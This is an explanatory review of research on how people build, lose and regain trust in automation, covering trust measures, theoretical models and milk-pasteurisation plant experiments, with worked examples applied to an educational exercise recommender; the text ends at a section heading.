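# How people build, lose and regain trust in automation, and what this means for AI recommender systems

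## What trust, reliance and reliability mean, and how they are measured

Research on trust in automation examines how people come to depend on machines that sometimes make mistakes, how errors change that dependence, and how people regain trust afterwards. The field took shape in the 1980s, when computers began to advise people in control rooms and other workplaces. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes early concerns that some users accepted computer advice that was plainly wrong, while some operators ignored information from their control systems.

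The engineers Lee and See define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes" in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review on which much later work builds. An autopilot fits this definition, and so does a recommender system, software that selects items such as songs, products or courses for a particular user.

Reliability is the share of occasions on which a machine does its task correctly. For systems that give advice, accuracy means the same thing. For example, a program might use a twelve-year-old's past answers to estimate which mathematics skills she has yet to master, and recommend one exercise each afternoon. She can do that exercise or choose another from a list. A recommendation is correct if she can learn something from the exercise, and wrong if it is too easy or too hard for her. If 80 of every 100 recommended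 exercises suit her, the program is 80% reliable.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Uncertainty and vulnerability both matter. If her teacher had already checked every exercise, the pupil would not need to trust the recommender. But the teacher hasn't, and the pupil could lose an evening's work and perhaps some marks.

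Lee and See separate trust from its causes and effects using a chain borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. For example, a pupil may believe that last week's exercises in a learning program helped her. Her beliefs can also concern how the program works and why someone built it. These beliefs lead her to form a favourable attitude towards the program, which is trust. She then intends to do today's exercise, and does it. This behaviour is reliance, which means using a machine or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because something can intervene at each step, such as the pupil running out of time.

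*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about colleagues and managers, places trust one step later in the chain. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Being willing to take a risk differs from taking it, and from finding the other party predictable. For example, a boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but this does not make employees feel safer bringing it.

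Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for cases where the person trusting sees the trusted party as acting with volition. An exercise recommender hardly meets that condition, but automation researchers have adopted the model anyway. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, argue that the two definitions are compatible if the word "trust" is not used for both. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but then stays on her usual road. She has the attitude that Lee and See describe, but she weighs it against the risk she sees in the situation, including how well she expects to do without the system. The result is the willingness, or in her case unwillingness, that Mayer and colleagues describe.

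### Too much trust and too little

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust below it. The corresponding behaviours are misuse, relying on a machine when one should not, and disuse, rejecting a machine that would help. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

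Trust can be well calibrated on average and still be too high or too low in particular cases. If a recommender chooses well in fractions and badly in geometry, and a pupil trusts it equally in both, her trust has what Lee and See call low functional specificity, even if its overall level is right. They use "resolution" for how well trust distinguishes more capable machines from less capable ones. Someone whose trust has poor resolution trusts a program that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

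Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of "appropriate" trust. One of the first studies to use the term "trust calibration" defined it by behaviour, as the relation between a system's reliability and how much its users rely on it. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, observe that studies still use the same count, how often people follow the AI, to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance.

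Outcome feedback is information, received after a decision, that shows whether the machine's output was right, such as a test result that shows whether a recommended exercise helped. A trust violation is an event, usually an error, that lowers trust. Trust repair is the recovery of trust after a violation, either because the machine performs well again or because of something else it does, such as displaying an apology.

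### Two ways for an alarm to err

A single reliability figure doesn't show whether a machine's errors are misses, where it fails to signal a real problem, or false alarms, where it signals a problem that isn't there. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) compared two aids that were equally reliable but made opposite errors. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, some unaided and some with a spoken alert. Over 80 trials, half of them with a real failure, one aid caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Each was therefore right on 48 of the 80 trials, or 60%. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

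False alarms did more harm than misses. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms scored 2.04 on d′, a measure of how well people tell real failures from normal readings, compared with 2.61 for those whose aid was prone to misses and 3.03 for those with no aid. The false-alarm group also steered worse than students with a perfect aid, even while the alarm was silent, presumably because they kept checking the gauge themselves. Each group had only about eight people, and the difference in steering between the two flawed aids was not statistically significant.

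In studies of alarms, "reliance" has a narrower meaning. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when no alert sounds. Lee and See's broader sense of reliance covers both.

A recommender can make both errors too. It can offer an exercise that does not suit the pupil, or leave out one that would have. She will notice many of the unsuitable exercises but almost none of the omissions, since she never sees what was left out, so her trust can only respond to the errors she notices.

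### How researchers measure trust

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogues thirty measures and sorts them into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals such as heart rate. The most common were scales that researchers had made up for their own study, often a single question. A well-known early example is "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" Because a person can answer one question in seconds, experimenters can ask it after every trial and track changes in trust. However, wordings differ from study to study, which makes the results hard to compare, and a single question gives researchers no way to check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other.

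Researchers most often cite the questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate its twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven are favourable, including "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I can trust the system". Researchers usually reverse the five negative ratings and average all twelve.

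McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested whether the questionnaire still works for present-day AI. One of the systems they described to participants was an assistant on a comparison site that recommends phone plans. Trust averaged 3.38 among participants who read that its previous top suggestion had turned out to have poor reception and too little data, and 5.03 among those who read that the suggestion had worked out well. In a separate study, trust averaged 2.83 when the assistant had put sponsored plans first without saying so, and 5.09 when sponsorship played no part. Concealed sponsorship thus lowered trust at least as much as bad advice did. McGrath and colleagues also cut the questionnaire down to three statements, on confidence, reliability and trust, and this short form detected the effects of both bad advice and concealed sponsorship.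 However, participants only read descriptions of these systems and said what they would do, with no phone plan of their own at stake.

Kohn and colleagues cite findings that the questionnaire is less sensitive than some alternatives and biased towards positive answers, and that trust and distrust may be separate things rather than opposite ends of one scale. Respondents can also misunderstand the word "system". In pilot tests for *Humans vs. Robots*, a study of how people use pointing gestures, some participants took it to mean the stage set-up in the video rather than the hand that pointed, so the researchers replaced the word. A pupil rating "the system" might mean the recommender, the app around it, or the school's whole platform.

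Researchers can also measure reliance from people's behaviour, without asking them questions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice. In 20 of them, people first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision. Researchers can then calculate the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people changed after seeing it. Neither depends on whether the advice was right, but measures of over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) do. Two stricter measures include only cases where advice could change the result. One is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and the other is how often people who started out right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

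### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Kohn and colleagues report that trust ratings and behaviour are only loosely correlated. A busy operator may leave the machine in charge because they have no attention to spare, which an observer would mistake for trust. When much is at stake, people fall back on themselves instead. Lee and Moray argued in the 1990s that self-confidence also matters, because operators rely on a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand. Two pupils who give the recommender the same rating can therefore behave quite differently if only one of them thinks she is hopeless at mathematics.

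Social concerns can even lead people to rely more on the source they trust less. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI answers yet relied on them heavily. They trusted human teaching assistants more but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Agreement with a recommendation may also have nothing to do with trust. A pupil who would have picked the recommended exercise anyway adds to the agreement fraction without relying on the recommendation.

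### Why matching trust to accuracy is not enough

Suppose that each day the pupil must pick the exercise she most needs from several, and her teacher can say afterwards whether she picked correctly. The recommender is right 80% of the time. On her own, she is right 60% of the time, both on days when the recommender is right and on days when it is wrong.

| What the pupil does | Calculation | Correct choices |
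|---|---|---|
| Always follows the recommender | 0.80 | 80% |
| Follows it on 80% of days, at random | 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 | 76% |
| Follows it on 90% of days, at random | 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 | 78% |
| Spots half its errors, never rejects good advice | 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 | 86% |

The pupil in the second row does worse than one who always follows the program, although she seems well calibrated. She knows that the program is right 80% of the time, and she follows it 80% of the time. But each time she rejects its advice at random, she swaps an 80% chance of being right for a 60% chance. Rejecting advice helps only when she has some reason to think that this particular piece of advice is bad. The last pupil has such reasons. The program is wrong on 20% of days, and she catches half of those errors. On the days when she catches one, her own choice is right 60% of the time.

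She follows the recommender on 90% of days, as often as the pupil in the third row, but finishes eight points ahead. Counting how often each pupil followed the advice would not distinguish them, and neither would their trust ratings if those were the same.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this into a general method. Their baseline is the score of the person or the aid working alone, whichever is higher, here 80%. A person with an aid should at least beat that. Their benchmark is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the same information. If people can spot at most half of the recommender's errors from the screen, the benchmark is 86%. They then split the shortfall into two losses, one from following the aid too often or too seldom overall, and the other from failing to distinguish cases where the aid is better from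 cases where the person is. Telling people how accurate the aid is may correct the first loss, but it doesn't help them spot which piece of advice is wrong. Guo and colleagues count only cases in which person and aid disagree, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one the person followed.

These calculations all depend on the teacher being able to say which exercise was the right one. Benk and Sokol object that calibration always assumes such a judge exists, and that many real decisions have none because goals are unclear or shift during the decision. They make the same objection to the framework of Guo and colleagues, which takes the payoffs as known. For an exercise recommender, this is a practical problem. Unlike a wrong answer to a sum, which shows at once, a badly chosen exercise may show only in a test weeks later, when its effect is mixed up with that of everything else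 the pupil did in between.

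## Theories of how people come to trust a machine

Most theories of trust in machines started as theories of trust between people. Muir drew on research on couples in papers from 1987 and 1994, and later researchers added a model of trust between colleagues. This gave the field a useful vocabulary, but also assumptions about motives and character that fit a spouse or a manager better than an automatic controller for a steam pump.

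### From couples and colleagues to machines

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and separated three components of trust. Predictability is based on a partner's specific actions. For example, if he has come home when he promised to, he probably will tonight. Dependability is based on a judgement of the partner's character, such as that he is honest. Faith is a feeling of security about the partner's motives, and it extends to situations the couple has never faced. The researchers expected these components to develop in that order, as a person moves from watching what a partner does to judging what the partner is like.

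Looking back after four decades in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. A later study by Miller and Rempel followed couples for two years. Changes in trust were tied more closely to how people explained their partner's behaviour in a conflict than to the behaviour itself. People's willingness to credit their partner with good motives, even when they felt that he or she had behaved badly, predicted whether trust grew.

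Mayer and colleagues trace trust at work to three qualities that one person sees in another. Ability covers skills in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an engineer with an analysis but not with an important customer. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Benevolence means wanting to do that person good, apart from any profit motive. In their example, a knowledgeable and honest mentor who feels no attachment to an employee may use the mistakes she confides to help the company at her expense. A kind mentor without ability could wreck her career by telling the wrong people about them. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at first, because other people can vouch for it, while people see evidence of benevolence only as they deal with someone.

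*The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, explains that Muir combined a model of how trust develops in couples with a list of expectations by the sociologist Bernard Barber. Barber had argued that people who trust expect the natural and social order to persist, others to do their jobs competently, and those with a duty of care to put other people's interests above their own. On Muir's account, an operator learns to trust an automatic controller much as one spouse learns to trust another. She first judges it by whether its output is predictable, later regards it as dependable, and eventually has faith that it will cope with conditions she has never seen.

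This order did not hold up well when Muir and Moray (1996) tested Muir's model on a simulated plant in *Trust in automation. Part II*. Faith mattered early in the relationship and predictability later. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen much of its work. People often meet a machine this way, with a clear statement of its purpose and no record to judge it by, whereas newlyweds have usually had more time to observe each other.

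Lee and See therefore drop fixed stages. They use three headings from Lee and Moray (1992) to group the influences on trust in automation: performance (what the machine achieves), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). A person can learn about any of these first, depending on what information is available. Lee and See sort the older models under the same headings, and the table adds an example for a program that recommends exercises to a pupil.

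| Basis of trust | Trust in a partner | Trust in a colleague | Trust in an exercise recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictability | Ability | Last week's exercises helped her |
| Process | Dependability | Integrity | It chooses exercises from her own past answers, which seems sensible |
| Purpose | Faith | Benevolence | Someone built it to teach her mathematics |

Zuboff's field study of workers adapting to computerised plants, published in 1988, fits the same rows of the table. The workers' trust came first from trial and error, then from understanding the technology, and finally from what Zuboff called a leap of faith.

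### Lee and See's model, step by step

In Lee and See's model, a person's beliefs about a machine shape her trust in it, her trust shapes her intention to rely on it, and her intention shapes whether she does. What she does with the machine then affects what she learns about it, which in turn shapes her beliefs.

The loop starts with the information the pupil gets. Most of it comes through a screen, which shows the recommended exercise and perhaps a line explaining why the program chose it. Some comes from other people, such as a classmate who complains that the program is useless. The information may be about the whole platform or only its choice of fractions exercises.

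A student using a learning program can turn information about it into beliefs and trust in three ways. She may reason analytically, counting how many of last week's exercises helped. She may reason by analogy, trusting the program as much as she trusts other school software. Or she may react emotionally, for example with irritation when an exercise baffles her. Lee and See give most weight to feeling, which they think influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Reputation can also affect how people respond to a machine. In an experiment Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this.

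People also infer one basis of trust from another. A pupil whose exercises suit her may infer that the process for choosing them is sound, and then that its designers meant well. Trust suffers when these inferences conflict. If the screen describes an exercise as "chosen for you" but she finds that the whole class has the same one, she has reason to doubt the process even if the exercise suits her.

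A pupil's trust in a program is one of several influences on what she intends to do. Lee and See also list workload, the effort of starting the program, perceived risk and self-confidence. They allow for exploration too, when people accept a worse result for a while to find out how a machine behaves. Mayer and colleagues propose a simpler rule, that a person takes the risk if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives. A pupil whose trust hasn't changed may therefore follow the program in October and ignore it the night before an exam.

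If she then relies on the program, the result also depends on how capable it is that day. Lee and See give bad weather and poor maintenance as examples of things that degrade a machine's performance. An exercise recommender also performs worse at times, such as at the start of a new topic, when it has few of her answers to work from. She sees how the exercise went, and the loop starts again with that result as new information.

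The 2025 paper *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* builds on this model by examining how people judge a system's trustworthiness. If they judge it wrongly, their trust will be wrong too, however sensibly they act on the judgement.

### How closely trust follows the machine

Well-calibrated trust can still have poor resolution or low functional specificity, and it can also lag behind changes in the machine. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" to mean how closely trust follows these changes. A pupil whose trust has high temporal specificity relies on the program less in the first week of a new topic and more once the program has some of her answers to work from. If her trust has low temporal specificity, it reflects only the program's average performance over the long run.

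Lee and Moray's analysis of operators' trust over time suggested that it changes according to a first-order differential equation. A person's trust then moves towards the machine's current performance quickly at first and more slowly as the gap closes. In a weekly version, with trust and reliability both on a percentage scale, this becomes:

new trust = old trust + k × (reliability − old trust)

Here k is the share of the gap that closes each week. Suppose k is one quarter, the pupil's trust has settled at 60, and an update lifts the program's reliability from 60% to 90%. Her trust is 67.5 after one week, 80.5 after four and 87 after eight, so she undertrusts the program for those two months. Her trust was well calibrated before the update, and its only flaw is low temporal specificity. Lee and See warn that such a lag can make reliance unstable, because people respond to the machine as it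 was some time ago.

### Why an undertrusted machine can stay undertrusted

The calculation assumes that the pupil keeps using the program, but Lee and See's loop gives a reason she might not. People tend not to use a machine they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and have no reason to trust it more.

Under Lee and Moray's rule, people rely on a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a small difference in self-confidence can lead to a large difference in trust. Suppose two pupils both trust the program at 60 when the update arrives. One rates her own ability to choose exercises at 55, so she follows the program, sees it improve, and within four weeks trusts it at about 80. The other rates herself at 65, so she chooses her own exercises, doesn't see the improvement, and still trusts the program at 60 a year later. Real people don't switch this sharply,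 but Lee and See think this feedback between trust and use helps explain why some operators drift to fully automatic control and others to fully manual control. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee raise a similar possibility for crews on long space missions. Earlier studies assumed that team members' trust in automation converges, but most of those studies lasted only hours or days. Over a long mission, small disturbances might lead to very different levels of trust.

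The loop can also sustain too much trust. People check a trusted machine less often, so they may miss some of its faults and trust it more and more.

The strength of the loop depends on what people can observe without relying on the machine. An operator can't watch a controller run a pump unless she hands the pump over. A person looking for targets on a display can check the computer's cues against the picture without following them. An exercise recommender falls between these cases. The pupil can read the recommended exercise before turning it down, and she may notice that it looks too easy, but she can't find out whether it would have taught her anything unless she does it. A film recommender is easier to check, since a friend may see a film that the user declined and tell her about it.

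For many recommenders the loop is worse than the one Lee and See describe. A pump controller that nobody uses works as well as it did before. But a program that estimates a pupil's skills from her answers has less data when she stops answering, so its recommendations may get worse, which would make her low trust more justified the longer she stays away.

Under the model, a pupil who does not rely on the program can still get evidence about it. She may try an exercise out of curiosity, or hear from a classmate that the program has improved. Lee and See advise designers to show a machine's past performance, which would give her evidence before she relies on it. A teacher can also require the class to do the recommended exercises for a fortnight, so that every pupil has some experience to judge by, although their compliance would not then show that they trust the program.

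### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Lee and See mention predisposition, culture and context but focus mostly on the loop. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, focus more on why people differ. They reviewed 101 papers, containing 127 experiments from 2002 to 2013, and sorted the variation into three layers. Marsh and Dibben had proposed a similar scheme earlier, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*.

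Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is influenced by age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty, risk, and the person's workload, mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system, and Hoff and Bashir divide it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust forms before the person uses the system, based on its reputation and their experience with similar ones. Dynamic learned trust forms during use. These kinds of trust can coexist. For example, a pupil may be wary of computers in general, expect a program to work well because her sister liked it, trust it less during exam week, and lose some confidence in it after a bad exercise.

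A trusting disposition is different from gullibility. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Disposition should matter most when a person knows little about the system. *More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in a service robot, similarly assumed that general trust in automation affects people's trust before they use a system, which in turn affects their trust during use.

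The distinction between initial and dynamic learned trust also helps reconcile two findings in Lee and See's review that seem to conflict over whether high expectations protect trust. People who expect a machine to be perfect may abandon it when they find that it isn't, yet trust holds up better when a machine starts out reliable and then declines than when it starts out poor and improves. The people who expected perfection had initial learned trust, which they formed before using the machine, while those who began with a reliable machine had dynamic learned trust, built on a run of successes. If this reading is right, people who have only seen an advertisement for a recommender and people who have had a good first month with it could give it the same trust rating, but the first group would be more likely to abandon it after its first bad mistake.

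### What the theories imply about errors and repair

Suppose that in the pupil's third week the system recommends an exercise far too hard for her, and she wastes an evening on it. All the theories imply that her trust will fall, but they differ on how far and on what would restore it.

If trust in machines works as Rempel describes it between partners, a user's trust in a program depends a lot on their history with it. People explain away a single lapse by someone with a good record. After repeated lapses they also start to reinterpret the past, and one serious betrayal can destroy trust outright. Rempel argues that trust falls more easily than it rises because high trust leaves almost no room for doubt, so good behaviour can add little to it and bad behaviour can take away a lot. To rebuild trust, the offender has to do what built it originally, to a higher standard, and both people have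 to commit themselves to the effort. A program can't commit itself to anything, but the user can still decide to give it another chance, which in Lee and See's terms keeps the loop between trust and use running.

According to Mayer and colleagues, the outcome changes the pupil's view of the program's ability, integrity or benevolence, and the remedy depends on which of these she doubts. If she concludes that the program is bad at judging difficulty, well-chosen exercises should restore her trust, at least in that domain. If circumstances forced the error, an explanation may help. In one of their examples, employees doubt a manager's integrity after an inconsistent decision until they learn that the order came from above. The pupil might likewise forgive the program on learning that her teacher had restricted it to chapter nine. Research on repairing trust between people has built on this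 division by testing whether apologies or denials work better after failures of competence and of integrity.

On Muir's account, an error damages trust more early on than later. In the third week, the pupil's trust rests on predictability alone, so an unpredictable exercise removes most of its support. A year later, faith would reduce the damage. Muir and Moray found that faith can come first, but there is little reason to expect faith drawn from a written description to give the same protection, because it is closer to Hoff and Bashir's initial learned trust than to the security of a long marriage. *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) describes a computer model of learned trust and counts the greater impact of early breaches among the established findings the model is meant to explain.

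Lee and See's model gives the most detailed predictions. Her trust should fall gradually, with the largest drop immediately after the error. If the error was temporary, trust should recover as good exercises follow. If the fault is permanent, trust should keep falling until she understands the fault well enough to work around it. She could therefore regain some trust in a program that always sets geometry too hard, even if it never improves, because she can skip its geometry exercises and use the others. But if she has stopped using the program, she won't find out that an error was temporary or learn to work around a permanent fault.

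In Hoff and Bashir's scheme, the error changes her dynamic learned trust but should not change her general disposition to trust. If she follows the program less the next day, a researcher can't be sure the error was the reason, because an approaching exam would raise the risk and have the same effect. Culture may also affect how trust recovers. Lewis and colleagues expect people in societies with strong deference to authority to trust a machine quickly if they see it as an authority, but to regain trust slowly after a violation.

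The theories disagree most about errors that people blame on motives. If trust depended only on performance, ten good exercises would repair the harm whatever the pupil thought had caused it. According to the models from human relationships, they would not if she had decided that the program was working against her. Lee and See agree with the human models, arguing that trust based on an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based only on its reliable performance. They base this on the 1985 study of couples that Rempel now calls under-powered. The evidence from studies of machines is also weak. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was, and Lewis and colleagues note that evidence that anything beyond performance matters has mostly consisted of correlations between questionnaire answers and use.

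A theory with several bases of trust is also hard to test, because researchers can explain a large drop in trust after an error by saying that trust rested on one basis, and a small drop by saying that it rested on three. Some critics, cited by Lewis and colleagues, call trust in automation an unfalsifiable "folk model" for similar reasons. Researchers can test the theory only if they measure what a person's trust rests on before the error happens.

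### Whose purpose a recommender serves

People rarely disagree about the purpose of a pump controller, because the designer, the factory owner and the operator all want the pump to keep running. But the company that owns a recommender may gain from a choice that does the user no good.

Lee and See define purpose as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent, and match it to benevolence. But a recommender can fit its designers' intent without showing the customer any benevolence, as when a shop builds one to clear slow-selling stock and uses it for exactly that. The older definitions suit recommenders better. Mayer and colleagues exclude the profit motive from benevolence, and Barber's fiduciary expectation is that the trusted party will put someone else's interests first.

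Lee and See acknowledge that a machine has no intentions of its own, though it embodies those of its designers. A user who trusts a recommender's purpose is therefore trusting a company. This affects how far distrust spreads after a violation. Lewis and colleagues report that operators who saw a fault in one part of a plant's automation came to distrust other functions that the same subsystem controlled, but not independent ones. By the same logic, a badly chosen geometry exercise should damage trust in the program's geometry exercises. Evidence that the company steers pupils towards paid courses could damage trust in everything the company has designed, including the parts that work well.

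More parties have a stake in an educational recommender than in a shop's. The pupil may want to finish her homework quickly, while her teacher wants her to practise what she finds hard. The school wants better results for its money, and the company wants the school to renew its contract. The pupil may see a demanding exercise as an error when her teacher sees it as a success. The exercise can also change what she thinks the program is for, especially if nobody has told her. She might take a run of easy exercises as a sign that the company wants to keep her on the app, when the real reason is that the program's estimate of her ability is too low.

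Better accuracy addresses only performance, so it may not repair trust that was lost for other reasons. Lee and See cite research on organisations in which reliable procedures could fail to win trust if they ignored people's concerns about values. On this view, a platform that has concealed that some of its recommendations are sponsored would need to remove or disclose them, and making its recommendations more accurate would do little to restore trust. Concealed sponsorship damaged trust in experiments by McGrath and colleagues, which supports the idea that people care about purpose, but the researchers did not test what would restore trust.

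Designers may have to choose between the process that performs best and one simple enough to explain. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, which people can understand well enough to trust appropriately. They suggest that a simpler, less capable machine will sometimes give better results. A rule such as "you got two of these wrong on Tuesday, so here is another" may choose slightly worse exercises than a complex statistical model, but a pupil who knows the rule can tell when it has gone wrong, for example because she was ill on Tuesday.

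### Chiou and Lee's objection

John Lee, who wrote the 2004 review with See, has since argued that its approach is too narrow. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) reviewed later work and concluded that researchers had concentrated on matching trust to reliability, so that people would rely on machines appropriately, and had neglected the relationship between person and machine and system-wide outcomes such as cooperation and resilience. Meanwhile, machines have become more capable and workplaces less hierarchical, so people who used to supervise automation increasingly work alongside it.

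Chiou and Lee want designers to support a continuing process of trusting, rather than aim for high or even calibrated trust. The machine contributes through what they call responsivity, roughly its capacity to adjust to the people it works with. They analyse trust in terms of the situation in which people decide, the signals that pass between person and machine, the sequence of their interactions and the strategies that develop. They suggest that in such settings, responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more to designers than reliability and reliance. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee make a related argument about newer AI systems, which can no longer be described as high-performing machines doing well-defined tasks under human supervision.

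The objection applies to recommenders because they change in response to their users. If a pupil skips three geometry exercises and the program responds with easier ones, its reliability in geometry partly depends on what she did, so she has no fixed level to match her trust to. Her goals may also conflict with her teacher's, and saying that the program is right 80% of the time means little until someone decides whose goals count.

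Responsivity can't replace reliability, though. A program that gives a pupil easier exercises whenever she complains is highly responsive, but she may learn very little from it. To tell helpful adjustment from indulgence, someone has to know which exercises improve her mathematics, which is a question about reliability. Mehrotra and colleagues sympathise with Chiou and Lee's view but add that AI systems will not become responsive in this sense until researchers have studied the values, social norms and conflicts involved.

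The older approach also still works well enough for many of the situations researchers have studied, in which a person spends an hour with a machine whose accuracy the experimenter has fixed. Chiou and Lee's case rests on a narrative review and a conceptual model. An experimenter could test it on recommenders by giving two groups of pupils equally accurate programs, only one of which adjusts to their objections, and comparing how much each group learned and how much they trusted their program.

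## Process-control simulations: trust after machine faults

To find out what an error does to trust, researchers needed a machine that would fail when they wanted it to. From the late 1980s they used simulated industrial plants, above all one that pasteurises milk. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes this plant in detail, having reprogrammed it to repeat one of the early experiments. (Jieun Lee is not the John Lee who worked with Moray and See.)

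In the simulated plant, a pump draws raw milk from a vat and sends it through a heater, and a valve sorts the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as pasteurised and flows to an output vat. Cooler milk goes back for another pass, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty, which shuts the plant down. She can set the pump's rate by typing in numbers or leave it to an automatic controller, and can switch at any time. Researchers can therefore compare how much she says she trusts the machine with how much she uses it.

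### Lee and Moray's faulty pump

In 1992, Lee and Moray used the plant to track how trust changed from trial to trial. Over three days, their operators ran two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual setting, for 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. It then recovered, though not to its earlier level, according to Jieun Lee.

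Lee and Moray described these movements with a time-series model, which predicts each rating partly from the one before. In simplified form:

T(t) = a × T(t−1) + b × P(t) − c × F(t) + e(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t, P(t) is the plant's output, F(t) is the size of the fault (zero if the pump works), and e(t) is the part of trust the other terms don't explain. Researchers estimate a, b and c from the ratings. The first term carries forward part of the trust from the previous trial, as in the weekly formula for the pupil's trust. The fault has its own term, separate from any loss of output it causes.

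Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.04 and c is 2 (numbers invented for illustration), and the plant pasteurises 80% of its milk. Trust settles at 8, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.04 × 80 = 8. A fault of size 1 then cuts output to 70%, and trust falls to 5.6. The lost output accounts for only 0.4 points of this drop, and the fault itself for the other 2. If the pump works properly from the next trial on, trust climbs to 6.6, 7.1 and 7.5, and after five good trials it is within 0.2 of where it started.

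According to Raeth and Reising's US Air Force report, _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_ (1998), Lee and Moray also tried including events from two or three trials back, but this did not improve their model's fit. Older faults still matter in the model because they lowered the trust that carries over from each trial to the next. To predict how far fighter pilots would trust a cockpit aid, Raeth and Reising added a longer memory and a term for danger, based on their reading of the literature rather than new data from pilots.

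The simplified equation does not model a permanent fault well. In the example, trust would sink towards 2 if the fault and the lower output continued on every trial. But in Jieun Lee's account of the experiment, operators began to regain trust even while a fault continued. Adding a term for the previous trial's fault can allow for this, because a fault the operator has already met then reduces trust less than a new one. This fits Lee and See's idea that people can learn to work around a fault they understand.

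### Trust set against self-confidence

Operators' responses to the faults led Lee and Moray to weigh trust against self-confidence, an idea they returned to in a 1994 article. The article has the same title as John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), which reports four experiments on the plant.

In one of these experiments, a time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. These percentages include the effect of bias, so they don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves. For example, if an operator always prefers manual control, her bias predicts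 her choices regardless of how much she trusts the automation.

Jieun Lee's data give the idea weaker support. Ten engineering students each ran nine versions of the plant, which gave 90 cases. The pump ran automatically for an average of 31% of the time in the 33 cases where a student's trust in it exceeded her self-confidence, and 25% in the 49 cases where self-confidence was higher. Manual adjustments differed more, with 19 in the first group and 45 in the second. Trust and self-confidence also tended to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.6, perhaps because students grew more confident in everything as they learned how the plant worked.

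A pupil learning mathematics may likewise gain confidence in choosing her own exercises. She might then follow the recommender less often, even though it has made no errors and she trusts it more than before.

### Errors that cost no milk

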